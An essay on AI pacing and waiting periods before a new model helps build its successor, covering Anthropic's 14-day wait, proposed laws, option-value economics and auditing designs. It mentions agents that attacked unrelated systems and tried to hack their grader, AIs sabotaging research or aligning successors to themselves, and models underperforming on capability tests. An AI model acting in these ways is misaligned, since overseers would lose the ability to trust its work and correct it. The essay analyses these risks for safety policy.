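# Deliberate Pacing and Mandatory Review Delays for Reversible AI Safety Decisions

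## Why safety decisions become hard to undo

Deliberate pacing, in AI safety, means choosing how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. A review delay is a narrower tool for the same purpose. A company or legislature sets a waiting period between a safety decision and the actions that build on it, so that people can still reverse the decision if it turns out to be wrong. Some mistakes about an AI system's safety become apparent only after weeks or months, and by then a company may have trained new models, shipped products and dropped old methods based on the mistake.

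In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He warned that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He called for pacing, by which he means that companies take enough time to align their models (make the models' aims match what people intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls halting development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

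### AI systems that build and check their successors

Building a large AI model takes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting their results. AI systems now do much of both. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it still lagged far behind them in choosing what to investigate. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Anthropic said in June that this was not yet happening fully autonomously.

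The volume of code is weak evidence of faster progress. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa took the figures to mean that the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". Anthropic concedes lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.

Better evidence came in November from METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do. Its researchers spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's range is wide, at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards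 Potential RSI in 2027*), and the estimate drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026). Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, defines deference as having AIs do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors, managing outside risks such as rival AI projects, and making strategic decisions. People who hand over this much work will at some point be unable to check all of it. Under full deference, they trust the AIs with everything and would have no working way to contain them if they turned out to be badly misaligned. Under partial deference, people might keep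 a weak form of control or continue doing the work themselves in some domains. A company can also defer task by task, trusting AI output on some questions while checking or containing the AIs on others. Greenblatt expects this to matter well before full deference does.

Greenblatt also expects that avoiding deference to AIs will become ever less competitive. Yet much of the work in question is open-ended and conceptually confusing, and nobody can check its output effectively. He hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs that start out sufficiently aligned and wise would make their successors more so, and later AIs would repair many early mistakes. He is fairly confident that something like this exists but much less sure how hard it is to reach. Outside the basin, each generation could pass its mistakes on to the next, and people would have to find them. Greenblatt thinks that deferring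 in a rush carries huge risks and would much prefer to gain more time.

### Three judgments that an AI made

An AI-made safety judgment is a conclusion about safety that an AI system reached or largely produced. Anthropic describes several practices that fit or nearly fit this definition.

An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. If it finds none, that amounts to judging the change safe. Anthropic tested the reviewer on the company's own history and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but means it would have missed the rest.

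A Claude judge decides whether a coding session succeeded without correction from a person. The company uses these verdicts to track how well Claude handles tasks of varying difficulty, and put its success rate on the most open-ended tasks at 76% in May 2026. The verdicts measure performance, so they affect safety only indirectly. If the judge were too generous, Claude would look more dependable than it is, and users might supervise it too little.

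The most ambitious example is a study from April 2026 in which Claude-powered agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A company that had adopted the method because of the 97% figure would have discovered this weakness only after using the method in its production models.

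### The lag and the window

The harm from a wrong safety decision depends on what people build on it before they notice the error. A commitment is an action that builds on a decision and makes it harder to undo, such as training a successor model with a newly approved method or retiring the old method. The detection lag is the time between making a wrong decision and discovering the error. The reversal window is the time after a decision during which undoing it is still practical.

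Lags of several months are realistic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report was inadequately supported. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey of model use whose sample size and framing made it poor evidence about overall risk. METR then examined the August edition in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published that review sixteen weeks after July 15. Both of Anthropic's reports contain a company's judgments, not an AI's, and a plausible threshold crossing is not a proven error. But METR had unusually good access, and a reviewer with less would probably not have been faster.

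People can undo an error only if the detection lag, L days, is shorter than the reversal window, R days. If a rule forbids anyone to act on the decision for the first w days, commitments start w days later and the window stays open w days longer, so the condition changes from L < R to L < R + w.

In an example with invented numbers, a flaw takes 45 days to surface, but the window for undoing the decision is 30 days. Without a wait, the flaw is discovered 15 days too late. A 14-day wait extends the window to 44 days, which is still one day too short, while a 60-day wait extends it to 90 days and leaves 45 to spare. Any wait of more than 15 days would have been enough.

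Faster research shrinks the original window. If teams train successors and replace methods twice as fast, they reach the same degree of dependence in 15 days instead of 30. The flaw still takes 45 days to surface, so the wait must now exceed 30 days instead of 15. The 60-day rule still works because it gives a total of 75 days. A 20-day rule, which worked before, now gives only 35 days and fails. As the original window approaches zero, the wait has to cover the entire lag. Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) describes a similar problem in the last stage of AI development, when so much happens so fast, and at such high stakes, that developers are unlikely to recover from major errors.

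If AI speeds up the search for flaws as much as it speeds up building, the lag also halves, to 22.5 days. Even the 14-day wait is then long enough, because 15 days plus the wait is 29 days. The danger therefore comes from building that accelerates faster than checking. That imbalance seems likely, because much of METR's evidence of acceleration concerns tasks with clear answers, whereas the flaws that stay hidden longest are probably in the hard-to-check work that Greenblatt worries about.

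The formula also assumes that people can find a flaw before anyone relies on the decision. Some flaws appear only in use. For these flaws, the lag begins when reliance begins, so waiting delays the discovery and the commitments equally. Waiting helps only if people use the time to imitate real use, for instance in a limited trial.

### Finding errors sooner, or committing later

A decision that would fail the condition can be made to meet it in two ways, by shortening the lag or by lengthening the window. These correspond roughly to two of the "security factors" that Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* to describe how well a civilization copes with dangerous AI. In his simplified model, every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful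 systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, which widens the range. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, and risk evaluation is a weak flashlight for finding the slime, which is hard to see. Capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until they have melted the slime in front of them.

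Better tests, outside reviews and forecasts are all forms of risk evaluation, and they shorten the detection lag. Slowing the commitments lengthens the reversal window, which is mostly capability restraint. The match is loose because Carlsmith is concerned with whole levels of capability, while a delay can hold up one decision, such as a switch to a new monitoring method, without affecting capability research. Neither remedy does much alone. If nobody tests anything during a delay, the flaw stays hidden, and even an excellent test is of little use if it reveals the flaw after the window has closed, when people can no longer fix it easily. Amodei doubts the early calls for a pause on similar grounds. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, so extra time would have helped little.

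Carlsmith argues in a later essay that AI labor doesn't remove the need for restraint, even if thousands of automated researchers could do the safety work faster than people can. He agrees that automated alignment research helps a lot, but says it still matters how much time the AIs have. He especially emphasizes "building the brakes", meaning gaining the option to slow down if stronger evidence of danger arrives.

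### Technical and practical reversibility

The phrase "at acceptable cost" in the definition of the window covers more than computing. A decision is technically reversible if the company can load the old weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a checkpoint, a copy saved at one moment in training. Loading a checkpoint restores the model but does not undo the decision's effects outside it. The decision is practically reversible if people, products and later models do not depend on it, or can stop depending on it without great loss.

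Suppose an AI reviewer wrongly judges a system secure, a company stores a model on it, and thieves copy the weights. The company can still load any checkpoint it owns, but the copies now run on machines it does not control. Once the first copy is out, the company can no longer reverse the decision's effects, however quickly it investigates. Only a delay before the model went onto the new system could have helped, and only if someone had found the security flaw in that time.

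Adopting a flawed safety test becomes hard to undo gradually. Suppose a company adopts an AI-designed test for deceptive behavior, and the test misses one kind of deception. In the first week, only one team uses it, and going back to the old test takes an afternoon. Six months later, teams across the company have used it to choose which training runs to keep and which models to approve for use inside the company. Some of those models have helped build the next ones. The company can still remove the test in an afternoon, but every model that passed it is now in doubt.

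Reusing a flawed test makes this worse. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog points out that developers who repeatedly rely on the same tests, by trial and error, create selection pressure that undermines those tests. Developers discard versions that fail and keep those that pass, including any that pass because of the test's flaw. The longer developers use the test, the more of their surviving models may have the defect it cannot detect.

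### Four kinds of delay

Several kinds of rules can delay commitments. A waiting period, also called a deployment lag, is a fixed time after a model's training during which its developer may not use it to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic has announced a waiting period of 14 days. A cooling-off period is a fixed time between a safety judgment and the first action that relies on it. A pause point is a condition, set in advance, at which development stops until the developer meets a stated requirement. An approval gate blocks an action until a named person or body consents, however long that takes.

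Waiting periods and cooling-off periods add a known number of days to the window, whether or not anyone learns anything. A pause point lasts until the developer meets the requirement. An approval gate may add no time if the person in charge signs the same day.

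## When waiting is worth more than acting now

A delay has a cost every time a company uses it, and it brings a benefit only when there is an error to catch. The case for waiting therefore needs more than the possibility of a mistake. It rests on five premises:

1. Some AI-made safety judgments are wrong.
2. The errors would come to light with time.
3. Commitments accumulate in the meantime, so a late correction costs more than an early one.
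4. The people in charge would change course if they learned of an error.
5. Waiting does not itself close off options.

If all five premises hold, waiting gives people a chance to drop a bad decision while that is still easy. The bugs that Anthropic's code reviewer would have missed are reason enough to accept that some judgments are wrong, and the spread of a flawed safety test shows how commitments accumulate. Waiting can close off options if, for instance, a rival that does not wait gains a lead that nobody can overcome. The premises that errors surface and that people act on them are easier to overlook. If either is false, a delay has drawbacks and no benefits, however bad the errors are.

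### The value of an open choice

Economists first worked out the logic of such delays for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to take irreversible actions. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the argument with a planner who can develop a tract of wild land or leave it alone in each of two periods. Development is permanent. She knows what development would bring now, but not whether development or preservation will be worth more later, because a wild plant on the land may turn out to be valuable. If research shows whether it is valuable before the second period, she can use the result only if she has left the land alone, by preserving it if the plant is valuable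 and developing it if not.

Option value is what she gains from being able to learn, given that she has kept the choice open. Write P for the second-period value of preserved land and D for that of developed land, and E for an average over the possible outcomes. Then

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

The first term is her expected value if she learns the truth and then picks the better use, and the second is her expected value if she has to pick using only the averages. The difference is never negative, because she can always ignore what she learns.

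Fisher and Hanemann calculated an option value using partly hypothetical numbers for a wild relative of corn that grows in a remote part of Mexico. Expected future benefits were $3.111 billion with development and $0.763 billion with preservation, so comparing averages heavily favors development. The option value was still $0.328 billion. The planner should develop immediately only if the first-period benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

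Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't dislike risk. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested it on people in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* and found strong support, as subjects who expected more information took less irreversible positions.

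Waiting can still be the wrong choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected another economist who had confused option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of preserving land, which can be. They quote Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of development, and that one then weighs the reduced benefits against the costs as usual. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, similarly says that a business should invest only when waiting would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

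The value of waiting may also be modest. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world. According to the chapter, there is too little evidence to tell whether that result is typical.

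### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system judges a new monitoring method to be sound and has a 10% chance of being wrong. Adopting the method brings a benefit of 100 if the judgment is right and a loss of 400 if it is wrong. Acting now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50, so a company that had to decide today should go ahead.

Suppose the company instead waits while people test the method, at a cost of 10. If the method has an error, the tests have a 60% chance of exposing it, in which case the company drops the method. This reduces the chance of losing 400 from 10% to 4%, so waiting is worth 90 − 16 − 10 = 64. If the tests have only a 20% chance of exposing an error, the chance of the loss is 8% and waiting is worth 90 − 32 − 10 = 48, slightly less than the 50 from acting now. The two options are worth the same when the tests have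 a 25% chance of exposing an error.

The 20% case also shows the error Fisher and Hanemann were correcting. The tests prevent a loss of 400 in 2% of cases, so the option value is 8. This is positive, as the theory requires, but smaller than the 10 lost by waiting.

In general, waiting is better when

chance of error × detection rate × loss > cost of waiting.

If the chance of error were 1% instead of 10%, the left side could not exceed 4, so waiting would never be worthwhile if the delay caused a loss of 10. Delaying every judgment for the same time would therefore waste much of that time on judgments that are almost certainly right. A longer wait usually raises both the detection rate and the loss from delay, so choosing its length is a separate and harder decision.

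The detection rate should count only errors that people act on. If the tests expose 60% of errors but managers act on only 40% of the warnings, the effective rate is 24%, and waiting is worth 49.6, a little less than acting now. Managers could realistically ignore warnings when staff have already planned around the new method. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when businesses should adopt AI, repeats an older warning that not every decision made in stages is a real option. The firm needs a credible right to choose later, a limited downside and a meaningful decision to make at that point. A waiting period that ends in automatic approval, whatever the test results, leaves the firm no meaningful decision to make.

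The example also assumes that a sound method always passes the tests. If a sound method failed 10% of the time, the company would lose an average of 9 in forgone benefits, and waiting in the 60% case would be worth 55 instead of 64.

Waiting is worth less if the company can repair an error after acting, because repair reduces the loss that waiting could prevent.

| Loss if the judgment is wrong | Value of acting now | Value of waiting, 60% detection | Break-even detection rate |
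|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50 | 64 | 25% |
| 200 | 70 | 72 | 50% |
| 150 | 75 | 74 | 67% |
| 100 | 80 | 76 | 100% |

At a loss of 150, acting now is already the better choice, even though the tests are as good as before. At 100, even a perfect test would only make up for the wait. In the limiting case, *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* finds that uncertainty has no effect on when a firm should make an investment it can fully reverse. A company that loses little by returning to its old methods therefore needs fewer delays. But the loss can grow as a company comes to depend on a decision, which can move that decision from the bottom row of the table to the top.

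### When better information does not favor caution

The 1974 results cover cases where the choice is all-or-nothing or the benefits are proportional to the amount of development. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) examines other cases. When the choice is all-or-nothing, the prospect of better information always discourages commitment. A planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways also paves less if she expects to learn more, provided the total benefit is the sum of the benefits in the two periods.

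Saving is different because the prospect of better information can either raise or lower how much a person spends now. Spending is irreversible, since it leaves less money for later, so a person who will soon know more about investment returns has a reason to hold on to more money in order to use the information. But better information also improves the person's prospects, which is a reason to spend more today. In Epstein's model, the result depends on risk aversion, measured by a number that is higher for people who dislike risk more. The prospect of information raises saving when this number is below 1, lowers it when the number is above 1, and has no effect when it is exactly 1. Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers later.

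The older result applies fairly directly to adopting a monitoring method, which is close to an all-or-nothing choice. How fast to scale up a model, however, is a matter of degree. A developer that expects much better safety tests next year could reason like Epstein's saver and take somewhat more risk now, because it expects to manage the future better. The analogy is loose, but it means that expecting to know more soon is not by itself a reason to go slowly.

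Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think that economists made too much of the exceptions to the effect. They show that the conditions other papers had called necessary for the effect are sufficient but not necessary. They also argue that the effect does hold for Epstein's firm if caution is measured by how close a choice comes to the point of greatest flexibility. They accept two exceptions, which they call somewhat special and probably not important in practice. Their argument makes caution a sensible default, though not a universal rule, when a decision is hard to reverse.

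### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

So far, the information has arrived whether or not anyone commits. In their 1985 paper, Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which only development reveals its consequences. For example, an oil company learns whether there is oil off the California coast by drilling. When people can learn only by acting, the case for some action becomes stronger. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier shows that the irreversibility effect can then disappear, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

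It matters a great deal how much action is needed to learn something. If a few exploratory wells provide enough information, nobody has to develop the whole coast to get it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* makes the same point about businesses. A firm that only waits can watch AI improve, but it doesn't learn how AI would work in its own organization. With a pilot, the firm can learn this at a limited cost and leave the larger decision open.

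In AI safety, people can learn some things while they wait but have to act to learn others. For example, they can check AI-approved code for bugs without deploying it. But more time spent on small models would probably not have revealed that the method from Anthropic's April study did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning from scaling up a technology together with learning from waiting. At each date a firm chooses how far to scale up, and it can never scale back down. Larger scale increases society's gains if the technology is good and its losses if the technology is bad, but nobody knows at the start which it is. Scaling up risks locking in something dangerous, while waiting at a fixed scale postpones any benefits. The two sources of information can interact, as when a side effect of the technology becomes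 visible only after enough time has passed.

A regulator wants to steer this firm, but the firm knows at least as much as she does, and its interests differ from society's. It bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains, so it is too willing to take risks. The regulator can use taxes, payments or outright bans, and can base them on everything the firm has done so far. She looks for the rule with the best worst-case result, whatever the firm knows or wants.

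The first theorem states that an adaptive speed limit is such a rule. At each date, the regulator sets a cap on the scale of the technology. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. The regulator sets the cap at the scale she would choose if she ran the technology herself with only her own information, and she adjusts it as she learns. If the firm has no information beyond hers, no rule can do better than the regulator running the technology herself. If the firm knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. A firm that is too willing to take risks holds back only for a good reason, so society, which has more to lose, also benefits when it does.

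The second theorem concerns whether people would act on bad news. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where she would do better to replace it. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that is both time-consistent and robust to the firm's knowledge and preferences. The regulator can therefore keep to it without committing to it in advance, and the firm cannot gain by rushing or stalling in the hope of softer rules later. This removes one reason regulators might not follow through, but the model leaves out others, such as lobbying.

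A tight limit is not always right in the model. The cap restrains the firm only when the firm would otherwise scale further than the regulator would choose. The regulator holds back when the harm she might avoid by learning more first outweighs the benefits lost in the meantime. The cap can rise quickly if scaling is the main source of information or the technology already looks good. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that waiting is worth more if it also gives people time to make a dangerous technology safe, and that their results extend to this case. They suggest no particular limit for AI and think policy action may still be some way from justified.

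Two of the model's assumptions matter for AI companies. The first is that there is only one firm, so nobody can overtake it while it waits. The second is that scaling is completely irreversible. In practice, a company can sometimes withdraw an AI model or return to an earlier one, and the case for a limit weakens as this gets easier.

### Flaws that only stronger models have

The most serious objection to waiting is that people may learn almost nothing from it. Opponents of a pause argued this in 2023, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models. Alignment research depends on trying an idea, watching how a model behaves and correcting what went wrong. A pause would have confined researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which already behaved fairly well. If the dangerous flaws appear only in more capable models, researchers would have spent the pause studying systems that lack them.

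These opponents could also point to an earlier slow period. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing close to a general-purpose AI to experiment on. They worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments, and according to the critics, little of this proved useful for later models. The critics feared that a pause would bring those conditions back and that plausible but false ideas would take hold because no experiment could refute them. In the illustration, the detection rate would then be close to zero. At a rate of zero, waiting is worth 40 and acting now is worth 50.

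The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers would keep their existing models during a pause today. The objection also applies more strongly to a long halt to all progress than to a short delay of one decision. If a monitoring method fails on a company's current models, people can discover this without a stronger model. But the objection is right that people won't find flaws just by waiting, and it seems to me to deserve a fuller answer for flaws that depend on capability.

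Amodei accepts the objection for the models of 2023, and compares studying them to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Koh and Sanguanmoo likewise call the 2023 open letter for a pause premature in hindsight, since stronger systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. But Amodei argues that current models give researchers plenty to study. He cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Less severe incidents have occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. He believes that one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent them on alignment.

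The incident is good evidence that some worrying flaws are now visible, but it is no evidence that lessons from today's models will still apply to much stronger ones. Amodei also doesn't estimate how much researchers would learn from a year of study.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause with a later one of the same kind on the same path of development. The knowledge gained from a pause equals its length multiplied by how productive safety research is with the models available at the time. Some of this knowledge loses its value as models advance. An early pause protects more of the later models, but its lessons have more time to become outdated. The comparison must also include the risk people face during the pause itself. If research is equally productive at all times and its lessons never become outdated, the early pause is best. Postponing it is better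 only if stronger models make research more productive and the earlier knowledge would have become outdated.

Both conditions plausibly held in 2023. Amodei's evidence suggests that research on current models is already productive, which weakens the case for further delay, but it is unclear how quickly the findings become outdated. Developers can avoid part of the dilemma by training a stronger model and studying it under close containment, while putting off using it to build the next one.

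## Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next

Waiting periods apply inside a company because a flawed model can do harm there before any release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued against treating unreleased models as completely safe. Staff could misuse such a model, the model could act on its own aims, and thieves could steal its weights. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that an AI that automates research determines the goals of its successors, so people who wait until a dangerous successor is ready for release will probably step in too late.

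### A wait written into law

In the second part of his pacing essay, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He describes a spectrum of ways to use models in AI development. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. At the other, models would build their successors, and those would build theirs, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far, and he proposes a waiting period to draw a line somewhere in between. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could later lengthen the period substantially.

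Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reactor without shutting it down. Research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives this as the reason ASI would be delayed so little.

This kind of wait alone ends in automatic approval, but two of Amodei's other principles could add a decision at the end. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, government or licensed outside testers could block both releases and internal training, and capability thresholds would stop models that lacked matching gains in safety. If testers learned on day 50 that a model was deceiving them, someone would have the power to act. The law would still need a way to measure "significantly greater" capabilities, and a model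 just below that line would face no wait.

### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter waiting period. After training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. The company can use the model for safety and security work from the first day, according to Parekh, and the commitment's wording does not restrict other uses, such as serving customers. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a small first step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the period may get longer, and links the choice of 14 days over 60 to pressure from investors and rivals.

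The experiment differs from the proposed law in more than the length of the wait. Its trigger is broader on paper, since a model can advance the frontier without being significantly more capable than the last one. But Anthropic decides when training has ended, whether a model advances the frontier and which projects count as capability research, and it has made no permanent commitment. It is also unclear when the wait begins, because companies train large models in stages and staff can use a checkpoint from one stage while the next is still running. A wait that starts "after training" may not restrict such a checkpoint at all.

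Fourteen days, or ten business days, is short by the standards of outside testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR first received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three weeks on active evaluation. A company's own staff know the model and can start sooner, but they would have little time to follow up on a worrying result.

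### A fingerprint filed with an auditor

Anna Wang described a more detailed rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* on November 11, 2026, nearly three weeks before Amodei's essay. Under this rule, an outsider records when the waiting period starts.

A legislature sets a minimum wait of X calendar days. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training, and before using one it sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. Changing the weights changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The auditor can therefore check later which model the developer is using without holding a copy that could be stolen. For X days after sending the hash, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. After that, it may deploy the checkpoint widely inside the company.

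The hash proves that those weights existed on the day of filing, but not that the developer left them unused afterwards. To check that, an auditor needs records of use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a suitable log, mainly for tracking how companies divide their computing power. For each internal use of a model, the company would record the model, the time and any AI research jobs that the model launched. An auditor could compare those entries with the filing dates.

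Wang's rule is stricter than Amodei's because it bars staff from using the checkpoint even for ordinary programming during the wait. The company loses more, but the auditor doesn't have to decide whether a particular programming task makes future models more capable.

The rule covers a model family as soon as any of its checkpoints, from any stage of training, is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. A developer that wrongly claims a family is not covered faces a penalty, which Wang does not specify. An absolute capability floor excludes weak and harmless models.

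X would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Wang's reason is that more capable models have problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, such as those that arise when many agents work together, a task runs for a long time or a model keeps memories between tasks. For example, 10 days of testing at normal speed cannot reveal a fault that appears only after three weeks of continuous work.

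The developer may keep training a checkpoint's weights during the wait. Wang considered blocking that too, but decided against it because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each submission halted their training. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the halt, so the next model could make a larger jump once training resumed. The drawback is that, with a 90-day wait, the developer's strongest weights could be three months ahead of the checkpoint that testers are studying. METR's worry about theft applies to those weights even if no one at the company is allowed to use them.

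### A lag of nine months

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, tentatively proposes a far longer wait. Companies would be required to hold off on using a model to conduct or assist AI research until at least nine months after it finished training.

The group's main safety argument is that a waiting period delays when AIs can sabotage research or align the next model to themselves. Companies would also probably release models before they were allowed to use them for their own research, which would give governments and the public time to respond.

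The lag also restricts companies most when progress is fastest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best models gain 10 points a year on some capability index. A nine-month-old model is then 7.5 points behind. If the best models gain 40 points a year, the gap is 30 points. The group thinks people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, since they would expect it to restrict companies little. With a 14-day lag, the gap would be 0.4 points in the slow case and 1.5 in the fast one.

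### Choices in the design

A fixed number of days is easy to audit, and nobody can shorten it by declaring the tests complete, but it doesn't depend on what the tests find. A wait that ends when the model meets a condition, such as passing a set list of tests, lasts as long as the problems do, but it gives the developer a reason to prefer easy tests. A legislature could require both, because Wang's X is only a minimum.

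A waiting period could also require companies to release the model, rather than just allow it. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants companies to give the public at least 90 days with a model before using it to build its successor. He argues that if a company's monitors are too weak to catch a member of the public making a bioweapon, they are also too weak to catch a group of agents tampering with the next model's training data. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. This sets no minimum time for testing, because a company could release a model on the day it finished training.

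Patel's amendment would help find errors, because some flaws appear only in use, and during a public release millions of people use the model while capability research on it stays on hold. But he goes too far in treating the problems of public release as a subset of those of building a successor. A public model needs defenses against huge numbers of strangers, some malicious, while a company can restrict internal use to a small, vetted staff. Release also commits the company, since customers come to depend on the model and the company cannot recall the model's past outputs. Rivals could also use the model for their own research while its maker waits, though Patel suggests that released models might refuse such work. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this help to rivals plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but still favors releasing models before using them for internal research,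 at least once they can nearly automate that research.

| Design | Length | Start of the clock | Blocked during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | After training | Improving future frontier models |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | After training | Capability research |
| Wang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Filing of the hash | All internal use except safety testing |
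| AI Futures Project | About nine months | End of training | AI research, perhaps with exceptions |
| Patel | At least 90 days | Public release | Building the successor |

Another choice is which checkpoint starts the waiting period. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught several recent incidents, because these arose much earlier in development. That favors starting the wait early. But if it starts at the first checkpoint, the company may use weights that nobody has tested for long. Wang ties the wait to the exact weights, so even a small repair restarts it. If X is 30 and testers find a flaw on day 25 that takes five days to fix, the flawed model becomes available on day 30 and the repaired one on day 60, so a developer in a hurry might leave a minor flaw in place. Wang mentions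 a compromise in which the wait starts from any "sufficiently similar" checkpoint, but then someone has to judge similarity, and a small change to the weights can have large effects on behavior.

Under a lag, the restriction on each model eventually expires, so the models that do research keep improving, some distance behind the newest one. A freeze instead bars any model above a set capability level from AI research, however old it is. The AI Futures Project mentions such a cap, with a limit that could rise over time, as a more complicated alternative to the nine-month lag. Lotz reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed broader limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence at all.

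The two rules differ most on dangers that come with capability. Suppose a model is strong enough to sabotage research without anyone noticing. A nine-month lag would end on schedule even if nobody had learned to detect the sabotage, whereas a freeze would keep the model out of research until somebody raised the limit. But a freeze relies on accurate measurement, and a company could train its models to do badly on tests of research ability. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, partly by giving the models extra training on research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. The nine-month rule needs only a date, so it is much easier to start with.

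### Three hard cases

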